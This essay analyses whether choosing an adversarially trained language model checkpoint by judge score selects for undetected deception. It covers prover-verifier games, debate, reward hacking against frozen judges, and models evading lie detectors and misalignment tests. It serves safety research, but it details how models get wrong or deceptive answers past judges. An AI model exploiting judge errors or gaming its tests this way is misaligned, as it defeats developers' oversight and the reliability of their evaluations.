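# Choosing checkpoints by judge score, and whether it favours undetected deception

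## How developers choose a checkpoint in adversarial training

In adversarial training of language models, one model learns to give answers that a judge will accept, while an opponent, or the judge itself, learns to expose bad answers. The judge can be a person or another model. These methods matter most for tasks without an answer key. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) gives the examples of summarising long documents, open-ended research and questions that depend on value judgments.

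A training run makes thousands of small changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the developer periodically saves a copy of them, called a checkpoint. Suppose a run leaves twenty checkpoints that behave differently, and the developer has to deploy one without having the right answers to grade them against. An obvious way to choose is to put the same questions to all twenty, count how many answers the judge accepts, and deploy the checkpoint with the highest count. But a checkpoint can reach a high count either by answering well or by getting bad answers past the judge, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two.

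The choice of checkpoint matters even in ordinary training, where there is no opponent and the correct answers are known. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied 75 runs in which a model learned by imitating example answers, and found a median accuracy gap of 3.5 percentage points between the best and worst checkpoints of the same run. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, is less stable. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe runs in which one checkpoint does well on new problems and another from a nearby step does poorly.

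### The two games

In a prover-verifier game, the developer trains both a prover, which gives an answer and tries to get it accepted, and a verifier, which judges the answer. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game. The verifier is rewarded for reaching the right answer, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts, whatever the truth. In one example, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends coordinates, and the verifier looks at that patch of the image. When the image has no plus, the prover sends the most convincing patch it can find, and a good verifier rejects it.

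The order of moves matters a lot. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits to a strategy before seeing the particular problem, and the prover then responds, reaching an equilibrium (a point where neither player gains by changing) is equivalent to having a sound protocol, in which the right prover can get every true claim accepted and no prover can get a false one accepted. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. Real training only approximates these conditions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), who built a language-model version at OpenAI, note in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that neural networks come with no formal guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently. The prover and verifier may still be adjusting to each other when a checkpoint is saved, so the theorem doesn't cover checkpoints.

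Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school maths problems with known answers. In each round of training, they first train a small verifier to predict which solutions are correct, using a mixture of solutions from the base model and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then hold the verifier fixed and train a larger prover against it. The prompt assigns the prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. The prover is rewarded for convincing correct solutions in the helpful role and for convincing wrong solutions in the sneaky role. A developer would want to deploy the helpful prover, but both roles share one set of weights, so any checkpoint a developer picks from such a run has also been trained to write convincing wrong solutions.

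The other game is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced it as a zero-sum game in which two agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a later, asymmetric form, a proposer gives a solution and a critic earns reward for convincing the judge that the solution is wrong. The judge is a frozen model, meaning that the developer never updates its weights. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a single model to play both debaters in front of a weaker frozen judge. Irving and colleagues point out that the agents need only state their answers in actual use, so the developer can deploy the proposer without running the debate.

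### What a judge's score contains

An output is deceptive if the model has reason to know that it is false or misleading and gives it because the judge is likely to accept it. Write *d* for the deception rate, the share of a checkpoint's outputs that are deceptive. Write *q* for the detection rate, the share of those deceptive outputs that a given judge rejects, and *h* for the honest pass rate, the share of the other outputs that the judge accepts. The checkpoint's score *S* is the share of all its outputs that the judge accepts:

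$$S = (1-d)\,h + d\,(1-q)$$

The last term, *d*(1−*q*), is undetected deception. Suppose a checkpoint has *d* = 0.10, *q* = 0.60 and *h* = 0.90. Its score is 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85, and the 0.04 means that four in every hundred answers are undetected deceptions. A second checkpoint that never deceives and has *h* = 0.85 gets the same score, so the developer, who sees only *S*, cannot tell the two apart.

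The detection rate depends on both the checkpoint and the judge, because a judge that catches clumsy lies may miss careful ones. In prover-verifier runs, the verifier changes during training, so scores in the training log can't be compared directly across checkpoints. To compare them, the developer has to grade every checkpoint with the same verifier, and the ranking may depend on which verifier they choose.

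Most experiments measure how often the judge accepts a wrong answer, not *d*. If a model miscalculates without any sign of the error, its false answer is still honest in the sense above and counts towards *h*. A correct answer can also mislead, if the model reached it through a step it has reason to know is bogus. Kenton and colleagues grade only the final answer, and they acknowledge that a correct one can rest on flawed reasoning. So the rate of accepted wrong answers can be higher or lower than the rate of undetected deception. The sneaky role in the OpenAI experiment comes closer to measuring deception, since the prompt and the reward both call for convincing wrong answers. But the researchers ordered that deception, so it didn't arise on its own from a model's pursuit of acceptance.

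### Cycling and drift

Deception can rise during a run through cycling or through drift, and the two leave very different sets of checkpoints behind.

The inspection game, a standard model in game theory, shows how cycling works. A citizen can obey a rule or break it, and an inspector can check or not. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that the game has a single equilibrium, in which both inspection and violation occur some of the time. According to *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), if the citizen gains *g* from each violation and receives a penalty *p* for each one an inspector catches, violation is profitable as long as the inspection rate is below *g*/*p*. If the inspector loses *k* on each check and gains *r* from each catch, checking is profitable only while the violation rate is above *k*/*r*.

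In this example, a prover takes the citizen's place and a verifier takes the inspector's. With the made-up values *g* = 1, *p* = 4, *k* = 1 and *r* = 5, deception benefits the prover while the verifier scrutinises fewer than 25% of answers, and scrutiny benefits the verifier while more than 20% of answers are deceptive. The run starts with plenty of scrutiny and little deception.

1. With deceptive answers under 20%, scrutiny costs more than it recovers, and the verifier relaxes.
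2. Scrutiny slips below 25%. Deception now pays, and it rises.
3. Deceptive answers pass 20%. Scrutiny is worth its cost again and returns.
4. Scrutiny passes 25%. Deception loses more than it gains and falls, until it is rare enough for the verifier to relax once more.

The equilibrium is at 25% scrutiny and 20% deception, but the players may not settle there. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* reports periodic oscillation under replicator dynamics, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread at the expense of those with lower payoffs. Each player's equilibrium rate depends only on the other player's payoffs, so a harsher penalty for the prover lowers the equilibrium rate of scrutiny but doesn't change that of deception.

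A neural verifier has no inspection fee, so the analogy needs a substitute for *k*. It could be the honest answers that a suspicious verifier rejects by mistake, or the skills a verifier forgets when recent training examples no longer exercise them. Irving and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2018, that in unstable training, agents might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to it. Training each new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, as Kirchner and colleagues did, should help against this forgetting.

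A model can drift even without an opponent. A frozen judge's errors don't change, and a model that keeps training on that judge's reward finds more and more of them. The reward keeps rising after the quality of the answers has begun to fall, and nothing in the set-up corrects the drift. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

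In a run that drifts, the good checkpoints come before some turning point, and checkpoints get worse with every step after it. In a run that cycles, more honest and more deceptive checkpoints alternate, and the last one could be either, depending on when the budget ran out. A single run can both drift and cycle. The OpenAI prover can drift within each round, while the verifier is fixed, and can cycle across rounds, because the verifier is retrained between them. Two debaters could also cycle before a frozen judge as each adapts to the other, although Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling in their debaters.

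### The rules in use

The simplest rule is to keep the last checkpoint, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as common practice and which is hard to beat. Across 60 maths runs, Chang and colleagues compared it with picking the checkpoint that was most accurate on a few hundred held-out questions with known answers. The picked checkpoint was better by 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35, so they could not tell whether picking helped. Picking by validation loss, a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to the reference answers, was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. They also tried keeping the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer across all checkpoints, which requires no answer key. Its gain of 0.15 points was too small to distinguish from zero. None of these runs had an opponent. In an adversarial run, the agreement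 rule would favour whatever behaviour most checkpoints share, including deception if most of them deceive.

A developer can also fix the number of steps in advance, or stop when some condition holds. Kirchner and colleagues did both, running some training for 4,000 or 8,000 steps a round and stopping some when sneaky wrong solutions had become as convincing to the verifier as helpful correct ones. That condition makes sense for producing hard examples for the next verifier. It would be a strange way to pick a prover to deploy, because at that point the verifier no longer scores correct solutions above wrong ones. The helpful prover's accuracy was also falling by the end of each round, possibly because of the shared weights. Checking the condition also requires an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues write that they know of no principled method for stopping at a point where people can still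 easily check a model's solutions.

Other rules pick the checkpoint that scores highest on some measure. The easiest to apply uses training reward, which is already in the logs, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that it can favour checkpoints that look strong in training and do badly afterwards. Their alternative averages the training reward over only the questions on which the model was least certain. They tested it on models of about a billion parameters or fewer and report that it consistently finds better checkpoints. That claim seems a bit strong given their own results, since a half-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school maths scored 20.3% on a harder maths test under their rule and 21.5% under plain validation reward. The rewards in those runs came from checkable answers. If they came from a judge that the model could fool, the rule would still rank checkpoints by that judge's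 verdicts.

A more careful version scores every checkpoint on questions that the model has not trained on. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *PRAGREST*, which trains a model to understand implied meaning, for instance that someone who calls a town a chimney means that it is dirty. The model writes its own questions and reference answers, and a frozen copy of the starting model judges whether a new answer matches the reference. This isn't adversarial training, because there is one learner and no opponent, but the researchers still choose the checkpoint by judge score. They save a checkpoint at every step of reinforcement learning, then generate 100 new questions for each of six categories, discard any that appear in the training data, and give every checkpoint the same set. They select the checkpoint with the most accepted answers, or the later one if there is a tie. They say they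 do this to avoid the bias of hand-picking a checkpoint or defaulting to the last one.

Checkpoint selection uses the same judge and acceptance threshold that set the reward during training. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, describing selection accuracy as the training reward "computed on held-out data" (strictly, the part given for correct answers, since the model also received some reward for formatting). Held-out questions guard against choosing a model that has memorised its training set, but the same judge still scores the answers. A turn of phrase that gets wrong answers past the judge on training questions will probably do so on new ones. In the single-player baseline of Kenton and colleagues, the judge's reward on held-out questions kept rising while accuracy fell.

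The PragReST judge makes many errors that a model could exploit. Two of the researchers labelled 100 answers by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 80. The published precision and recall imply that it accepted 50 answers, including 11 that the researchers had marked as incorrect or left undecided. They did this check before the reinforcement learning, when no model had yet trained against the judge. All 11 may be honest mistakes, and there is no sign that the selection went wrong, as the smaller of the two main models rose from 73.4% to 80.5% on an outside test of pragmatic understanding. Any such ranking also depends partly on luck. With 600 questions and an acceptance rate near 80%, the sampling error on one checkpoint's score is about 1.6 points, though comparisons between checkpoints are more precise because they all answer the same questions.

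PragReST is an academic project, and a company choosing a checkpoint for a product may well combine several of these rules with safety tests that don't involve the training judge. The rule most relevant to deception is to rank checkpoints with a held-out judge, one the developer hasn't used for the reward or for any earlier choice among checkpoints. This removes the advantage a checkpoint gets from errors that only the training judge makes, but not the advantage it gets from errors both judges share. Once the developer has picked a checkpoint with the held-out judge and gone back to training, that judge no longer counts as held out for the next choice.

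## The case that the top score favours unnoticed deception

Because a judge gives an unnoticed lie the same score as a good answer, a developer who deploys the top-scoring checkpoint might be deploying the one whose lies most often go unnoticed. Whether this happens depends on how the checkpoints differ, and the score formula gives the exact conditions.

### When lying raises the score

Collecting the terms in *d* turns the formula into

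$$S = h - d\,(h + q - 1)$$

The bracket is the judge's acceptance rate for honest answers minus its acceptance rate for deceptive ones. Suppose *h* and *q* stay fixed while the model lies more. If the judge accepts honest answers more often than lies, the bracket is positive and each extra lie costs the checkpoint points. If the judge accepts lies more often, the bracket is negative and each extra lie gains points. More deception therefore raises the score exactly when

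$$q < 1 - h$$

In words, the judge has to catch lies less often than it rejects honest answers.

If a judge rejects 15% of honest answers and catches only 10% of lies, a checkpoint that lies half the time scores 0.875, and one that lies a tenth of the time scores 0.855. If the judge catches 30% of lies instead, the scores are 0.775 and 0.835, so the more honest checkpoint scores higher.

A judge may score a lie above an honest answer, because the honest answer may admit doubt or leave a gap showing, while the lie only has to look right. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) builds this preference into its experiments. A lie detector reads the model's internal activity and flags suspicious answers. A simulated cheap labeller grades the answers that aren't flagged, and picks an unnoticed lie over the truth about 73%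 of the time. A simulated expert grades the flagged answers and picks the lie about 12% of the time. These percentages come from reward values of 2 for an unnoticed lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a flagged lie. If the detector catches a fraction *q* of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2−3*q*, which is higher than the reward for the truth whenever *q* is less than a third. The researchers chose these values, so the experiments show what follows if labellers have this preference, but are no evidence that labellers have it.

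Judges that have been tested tend to stay on the safe side of the threshold, even when they are very lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested language models as judges of programming feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. That detection rate is poor, but it would have to be below 4% to meet the condition.

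Grade-school maths gives a similar picture. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its own verdicts about its own answers. Zhou's published rates imply that the model, acting as judge, rejected just under 4% of correct answers both before and after training. Over the same period, it went from catching 35% of wrong answers to catching 9%. Training moved the judge most of the way to the threshold without crossing it. (Both studies count wrong answers, not deceptive ones, so their figures only approximate *h* and *q*.)

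The argument would look weak if it depended on averages, but it doesn't, because a model need not lie at random. A lie gains little on a question the model can answer well, but may gain a lot where its honest answer would be "I don't know" or a visibly poor attempt.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and that the judge accepts honest answers to 95% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. A fully honest checkpoint gets 76 + 6 = 82 answers accepted. Another checkpoint answers the easy questions honestly and lies on all the hard ones. The judge catches half of the lies, so this checkpoint gets 76 + 10 = 86 answers accepted, which is the higher score. Lying helps because the judge rejects 70% of honest answers to the hard questions but only 50% of lies. The comparison has to be limited to the questions where the model lies. Across the whole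 test, the judge rejects only 18% of the honest checkpoint's answers, and comparing that with the 50% of lies it catches would wrongly suggest that lying lowers the score.

There is some evidence that a judge's errors concentrate like this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write code, with automatic tests in place of a judge. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others used a larger set of about a hundred per task. Some wrong programs pass the original tests, and the same ones pass every time, mostly on particular tasks that a check that takes little compute could identify before training. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main model's runs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and judged 48% of them (weighted by how often they occurred) to be wrong. The rest include cases where the larger test set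 was at fault.

However, Zhang's main result goes against the argument. The share of wrong programs that earned reward didn't grow over 400 training steps, and the two sets of runs ended only 0.2 percentage points apart on new problems. A correct program should nearly always pass a few simple tests, so the condition probably failed on most tasks. Zhang limits the finding to short runs of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Also, confident wording has no effect on a fixed test suite, so the suite is harder to exploit than a judge that reads prose.

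### A cycle in four phases

The argument is easiest to see when a run cycles. The table below uses made-up rates to follow a prover and verifier through one cycle of the inspection game. The verifier accepts 85% of honest answers throughout, so lying raises the score whenever it detects fewer than 15% of lies.

| Phase | *d* | *q* | Honest and accepted | Deceptive and accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
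| A: little deception, strict verifier | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.785 |
| B: little deception, lax verifier | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.765 | 0.090 | 0.855 |
| C: much deception, lax verifier | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.255 | 0.665 | 0.920 |
| D: much deception, strict verifier | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.255 | 0.140 | 0.395 |

A developer who saves one checkpoint in each phase and keeps the top scorer deploys C. Two thirds of its answers are lies that the verifier accepts. The average for the four phases is 0.229, so a developer who picked a checkpoint at random would expect about a third as much undetected deception. The last checkpoint might be better or slightly worse in other respects, depending on where the run stopped, but none of the other three has nearly as many undetected lies.

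The low detection rates in B and C may look like a convenient assumption. But the threshold that decides whether lying raises the score also decides whether training encourages it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common training method in which the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer becomes more or less likely according to whether its reward is above or below the group's average. In their simplest model, every answer is either right or wrong, and the checker makes mistakes at fixed rates. If *p* is the share of wrong answers, it changes as

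$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the spread of the rewards, both positive. *J* is Youden's index, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. With lies in place of wrong answers, *J* equals *h*+*q*−1, the bracketed term in the score formula. Wrong answers die out when *J* is positive and take over when it is negative. Rad and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards of a three-billion-parameter model as it learned to write Python. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

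*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives a related payoff threshold for a model that can either claim a program is correct, which the checker cannot verify, or submit an input that exposes a bug.

In the four-phase example, training increases deception in phases B and C, where *J* is negative, and reduces it in D and A, where *J* is positive. Rad and colleagues note that both error rates may drift as the model and the verifier adapt to each other, so their equation gives only the direction of change at each moment. That direction is enough to suggest that if deception rises during a cycling run because the verifier is rewarding it, deceptive checkpoints also have an advantage in the verifier's scores during that stretch. A developer who saves checkpoints often enough will save some from that stretch.

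The example stops working if the verifier accepts every honest answer. With *h* = 1, B scores 0.99 and C scores 0.965. The developer then picks B, which lies in only a tenth of its answers and whose undetected deception of 0.09 is well below the average. A perfectly honest checkpoint would score 1, which no deceptive checkpoint could beat. B and C tie when *h* is about 0.958, so C wins only if the verifier rejects more than about 4% of honest answers. Zhou's Qwen judge rejects slightly less than that, so B would narrowly win with it. A stricter judge in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B, rejected about a quarter of correct answers before the training and a third afterwards. Its higher rejection rate makes it much easier for a deceptive checkpoint to outscore an honest one, although this judge also rejected more of the wrong answers.

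A bigger problem with the example is that each score comes from the verifier of its own phase, as in a training log. If the developer grades all four checkpoints with one verifier, the result depends on why detection was so low in phase C. Suppose the lies in all four phases are equally hard to spot and only the verifier changed. The strict verifier of phase D then gives A and B 0.785 and C and D 0.395, so the developer chooses a checkpoint from an honest phase. The lax verifier of phase C gives A and B 0.86 and C and D 0.92, so the developer chooses one from a deceptive phase. But if the prover in phase C had become better at lying, some of its advantage would remain under a stricter verifier. The cycle therefore makes a strong case against choosing by logged scores, but a conditional one against choosing by scores regraded with one verifier.

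### With a frozen judge

A frozen judge can't relax, but a model that drifts can still lower the detection rate by finding more of the judge's errors.

Suppose the checkpoints of a run all lie equally often and have the same honest pass rate. Their scores then differ only in the last term of the formula, *d*(1−*q*), which is the rate of undetected deception, so the top scorer has the most of it. With *d* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.9, as the detection rate *q* falls from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2, the score rises from 0.69 to 0.78 to 0.87, and undetected deception rises from 0.06 to 0.15 to 0.24. The judge rejects only 10% of honest answers, so *q* stays above 1−*h* and lying more often would lower the score. Even so, making the same number of lies harder to detect always raises it.

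A checkpoint that never lied and had the same honest pass rate would score 0.90 and beat all three. But the developer would need to have saved such a checkpoint, and the more honest checkpoints may come early in the run, when the model is less capable. An early checkpoint that never lied but had an honest pass rate of only 0.80 would lose to the one that scored 0.87.

Zhou's maths experiment comes close to this case. Qwen3-4B answered each training question four times and judged its own answers without seeing the answer key. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had slipped from 21% to 20%. Accepted wrong answers therefore grew from about 51% of all answers to about 74%. Training also changed the judge, since it was the same model, but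 when Zhou graded a sample of the answers with a frozen copy of the original model, the acceptance rate for wrong answers still rose from 65% to 89%. A developer who ranked the original and trained versions by judge score would pick the trained one by a wide margin and gain no correct answers.

A repeat of the experiment with another model, Gemma-3-12B, is even closer to a developer's actual choice. Zhou ran the same training five times with different random seeds. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points without any detectable change in accuracy, and the judge accepted many more wrong answers than before. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly and there was no sign of hacking. A developer who kept the run with the highest judge score would have kept a hacked one. But the two clean runs show that this kind of training doesn't always produce hacking, and if all five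 had been clean, choosing by judge score would have done little harm.

Zhou also measured the effect of selection alone, without further training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. Choosing from 16 programs instead of taking one widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. Picking a program separately for each problem allows much finer selection than picking one checkpoint for all of them, so the effect should be smaller for checkpoints. How much smaller depends on how many checkpoints there are and how much they differ.

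These results are limited evidence about deception. To keep accuracy low, Zhou made the model answer without reasoning. When it could reason first, the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only about 9 to 13 points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right has little room to exploit the judge. A model that answers without reasoning may also be guessing, and a guess that happens to look good isn't clearly a lie.

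One possible reply is that the developer can measure the judge's error rates and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how. People label a calibration sample, which gives the rate *a* at which the judge accepts correct answers and the rate *b* at which it rejects incorrect ones. If *S* is the judge's raw pass rate, the estimate of true accuracy is

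$$\hat\theta = \frac{S + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

This removes the average bias when the error rates are accurate. Lee and colleagues found that raw judge scores can rank chatbots in the wrong order, and that the correction improves the ranking. But the method assumes that *a*+*b* is greater than 1, which rules out cases where wrong answers pass more often than right ones. It also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration sample as on the answers being scored.

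Training breaks the second assumption. For Zhou's original model, *a* is 0.964 and *b* is 0.349, and the correction turns the raw pass rate of 72% into an accuracy of 21%, which is right. Using the same rates to correct the trained model's 94% pass rate gives an accuracy of 92%, but the true figure is 20%. The developer would have to collect a new calibration sample for every checkpoint, and could then use the human labels to compare the checkpoints directly. Lee and colleagues found that, for all seven judges they examined on a chatbot benchmark, using the labels directly gave a less noisy estimate than using them to calibrate the judge.

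Hollinsworth and colleagues give an example involving deliberate falsehoods. They set their lie detector's threshold to catch 99% of deceptive answers, then trained models on the resulting labels. Afterwards, 34% of the answers from a one-billion-parameter model were deceptive and undetected, as were 14% of those from a 405-billion-parameter model. Even if every answer from the small model was a lie, the detector can have caught no more than 66% of them. The detection rate measured before training can therefore be far higher than the rate for the trained checkpoints. This happened even though the researchers used the detector only to decide who labelled each answer, not to calculate the reward.

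### Who argues for which part

Kenton and colleagues argue that without correct answers to check against, a developer can't tell when reward hacking begins or which checkpoint is best. In their single-player baseline, the judge's reward rose as accuracy fell, which illustrates the frozen-judge argument, at least for wrong answers. They propose a training method that stays near its peak for many steps, so that the choice of checkpoint matters less. They don't claim that choosing the top score tends to select for hidden deception, and they leave the effect of debate on deception to future work.

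*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, whereas an aligned model acts on what its developers intend. The two behave identically where the grader rewards what the developers intend, and the paper points out that a competent reward-seeker may score just as well as an aligned model. In that case the score can't distinguish the two, but it doesn't yet favour the reward-seeker.

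A reward-seeker can outscore an aligned model when the grader makes mistakes that the reward-seeker can predict. The aligned model keeps giving honest answers that the grader wrongly rejects, and loses points, while the reward-seeker gives the answers the grader will accept. Højmark and colleagues make this argument about training, where a grader that departs from the developers' intent pushes the model away from the intended behaviour. It also applies to choosing a checkpoint, since the same grader's score would rank the reward-seeker higher. A reward-seeker need not be deceptive, however. It has no reason to lie if it believes that lying will reduce its reward, and in one test by Højmark and colleagues, a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model mostly kept a promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty.

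Neither group states the whole thesis. It follows from their claims only if the checkpoints a developer is choosing between differ more in how well they get bad answers past the judge than in how often they give good ones. This was true in Zhou's maths runs, where accuracy stayed flat and almost all the change in score came from wrong answers that the judge had learned to accept or the model had learned to disguise. In a run where the model is still learning the task quickly, much of the difference in score could come from real improvement, and the top-scoring checkpoint could be the best as well as the most persuasive.

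## The case that choosing with a detector is safer than training against it

A developer can use a judge's score to change a model's weights during training, or to choose which saved checkpoints to keep afterwards. According to an argument from March 2025, a test for misalignment may stop working once a model is trained against it, yet still be a good way to choose between finished models.

### Testing finished models

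In the argument's example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to get around, because for any misaligned model that fails, some small change to its weights would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

Suppose the developer picks an idea at random and penalises the model during training whenever it fails the test. Training will probably find the small change and leave the misalignment in place. Nearly every model then passes, so passing is almost no evidence of alignment, and the chance that the model is aligned is still about 10%. This result depends on a guess about what training tends to find.

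Now suppose the developer keeps the test out of training and runs it only at the end. The developer discards any model that fails and starts again with another random idea. Out of 100 such models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass, while 90 are misaligned and 9 of those pass too. The developer therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model, after five or six attempts on average. This figure follows from the numbers, unlike the 10%.

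An analogy shows how choosing with a detector differs from training against it. Someone wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and her test is whether a person can translate one particular sentence. If she asks strangers in the street to translate it without warning, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If she instead puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, people who speak no French will look up the translation, and the money will go to more or less the first person who walks past.

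Supporters of the argument accept that it depends on having a decent test and enough aligned models. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Testing at the end still doubles the odds, but 2% is too low to rely on.

A published reply makes a different objection, which is that training against a test can also change how many models are aligned in the first place. Write *A* for "aligned" and *T* for "passes the test". In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

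$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\neg A\mid T)} = \frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

Training against the test usually lowers the first factor on the right, because misaligned models learn to pass, but it may raise the second. In the example, the first factor falls from 9 to 1, so training against the test is better only if it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%.

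That is a lot to ask, but the reply gives a reason it might sometimes happen. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake the test, so becoming more aligned may be its easiest way to pass, and its values may persist as it grows more capable. The same test could be nearly useless on the finished model, which is clever enough to fake it. The reply concludes that neither "always train on the test" nor "never train on it" is right in general. It adds that a developer with a good test and many attempts can do better than drawing ideas at random, by using the failures to work out which ideas to drop.

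### From separate models to checkpoints of one run

The 50% figure holds only if the attempts are independent, and checkpoints from one run are far from independent because they share a starting model, a reward and most of their training. In the extreme case, either all of a run's checkpoints are aligned, with probability 10%, or none are. A developer who tests checkpoints until one passes will eventually find one in either case, so the chance that it is aligned is still 10%, the same as without testing.

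In that situation the failures are more informative than the final pass. If the test's errors are independent from one checkpoint to the next, a model that passes at the first try has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 10% if the pass follows one failure, and to about 1% if it follows two. A developer who ignored the failures would badly overestimate the chance that the model is aligned. Most runs will be less extreme, and a run that cycles between honest and deceptive behaviour gives the developer a real choice between checkpoints, but choosing among twenty checkpoints is rarely as useful as making twenty separate attempts.

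The argument also assumes a pass mark, whereas developers who choose by score usually take the highest-scoring model. Suppose the test is scored out of 100, the pass mark is 80, and 18 models pass. Nine are aligned and score between 80 and 90. Eight of the nine misaligned models score in the same range, but the other has learned a turn of phrase that the judge almost always accepts, and it scores 97. A developer who picks at random from the 18 gets an aligned model half the time, while one who takes the top scorer always gets a misaligned model. A model that games the test can score higher than any honest model, but if the developer picks at random from those that pass, the higher score doesn't make it more likely to be chosen.

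In adversarial training, the assumption most likely to fail is that the model has never trained against the test. If the judge that ranks the checkpoints also supplied the reward, misaligned models had the whole training run to learn to satisfy it. In every row of the table, 10% of models are aligned and 90% of those pass, and only the pass rate of misaligned models changes.

| Misaligned models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
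|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

The overall pass rate climbs from 18% to 90%, which looks like progress to the developer, but a pass goes from fairly good evidence to no evidence. In Zhou's maths runs, the judge of individual answers similarly ended up accepting wrong answers almost as often as correct ones. Keeping the ranking judge out of the reward avoids this, unless that judge shares errors with the one that supplied the reward.

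Choosing a checkpoint applies much less optimisation pressure than training does. One choice among twenty checkpoints can carry at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information about which answers the judge scores highly, while training adjusts the weights using verdicts on many thousands of answers. The gap narrows if the developer selects repeatedly, for instance by changing the training recipe after each run and keeping the changes that raise the score. Supporters of the argument admit that people normally use validation scores this way, but reply that overfitting to a validation set is still a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to a training set. That seems right for ordinary machine learning, but here the validation score comes from a judge that the model has learned to persuade throughout the run.

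### How far one choice can shift deception

The size of the effect depends on how strongly the score goes together with undetected deception across the checkpoints. Call the rate of undetected deception *u*, so that *u* = *d*(1−*q*), and suppose that the checkpoints' scores and values of *u* are jointly normal, the two-variable version of the bell curve. If the developer takes the highest scorer of *k* independent checkpoints, its expected undetected deception is

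$$E[u_{\text{top}}] = \bar{u} + i(k)\,\rho\,\sigma_u$$

Here *ū* is the average across checkpoints, *σᵤ* is the standard deviation, and *ρ* is the correlation between *u* and the score. The remaining term, *i*(*k*), measures how hard the choice selects. It is the expected value of the largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general formula for ranked draws, which for the largest one becomes

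$$i(k) = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\phi(x)\,dx$$

where *φ* is the normal density and *Φ* is the probability of a draw below *x*. The integral has no exact general solution, as the independent writer Gwern notes, so people evaluate it numerically or look it up. Teichroew (1956), in *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics*, calculated the values for samples of up to twenty. They are about 0.56 for two checkpoints, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Saving more checkpoints makes the choice more selective, but with quickly diminishing returns.

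With made-up but plausible values of *ρ* = 0.3 and *σᵤ* = 0.1, the top-scoring of twenty checkpoints has 1.87 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.056 more undetected deception than the average one. If the average checkpoint produces 15 undetected lies per hundred answers, the chosen one produces between 20 and 21. With *ρ* = −0.3, the chosen checkpoint has 5.6 percentage points less undetected deception than the average one.

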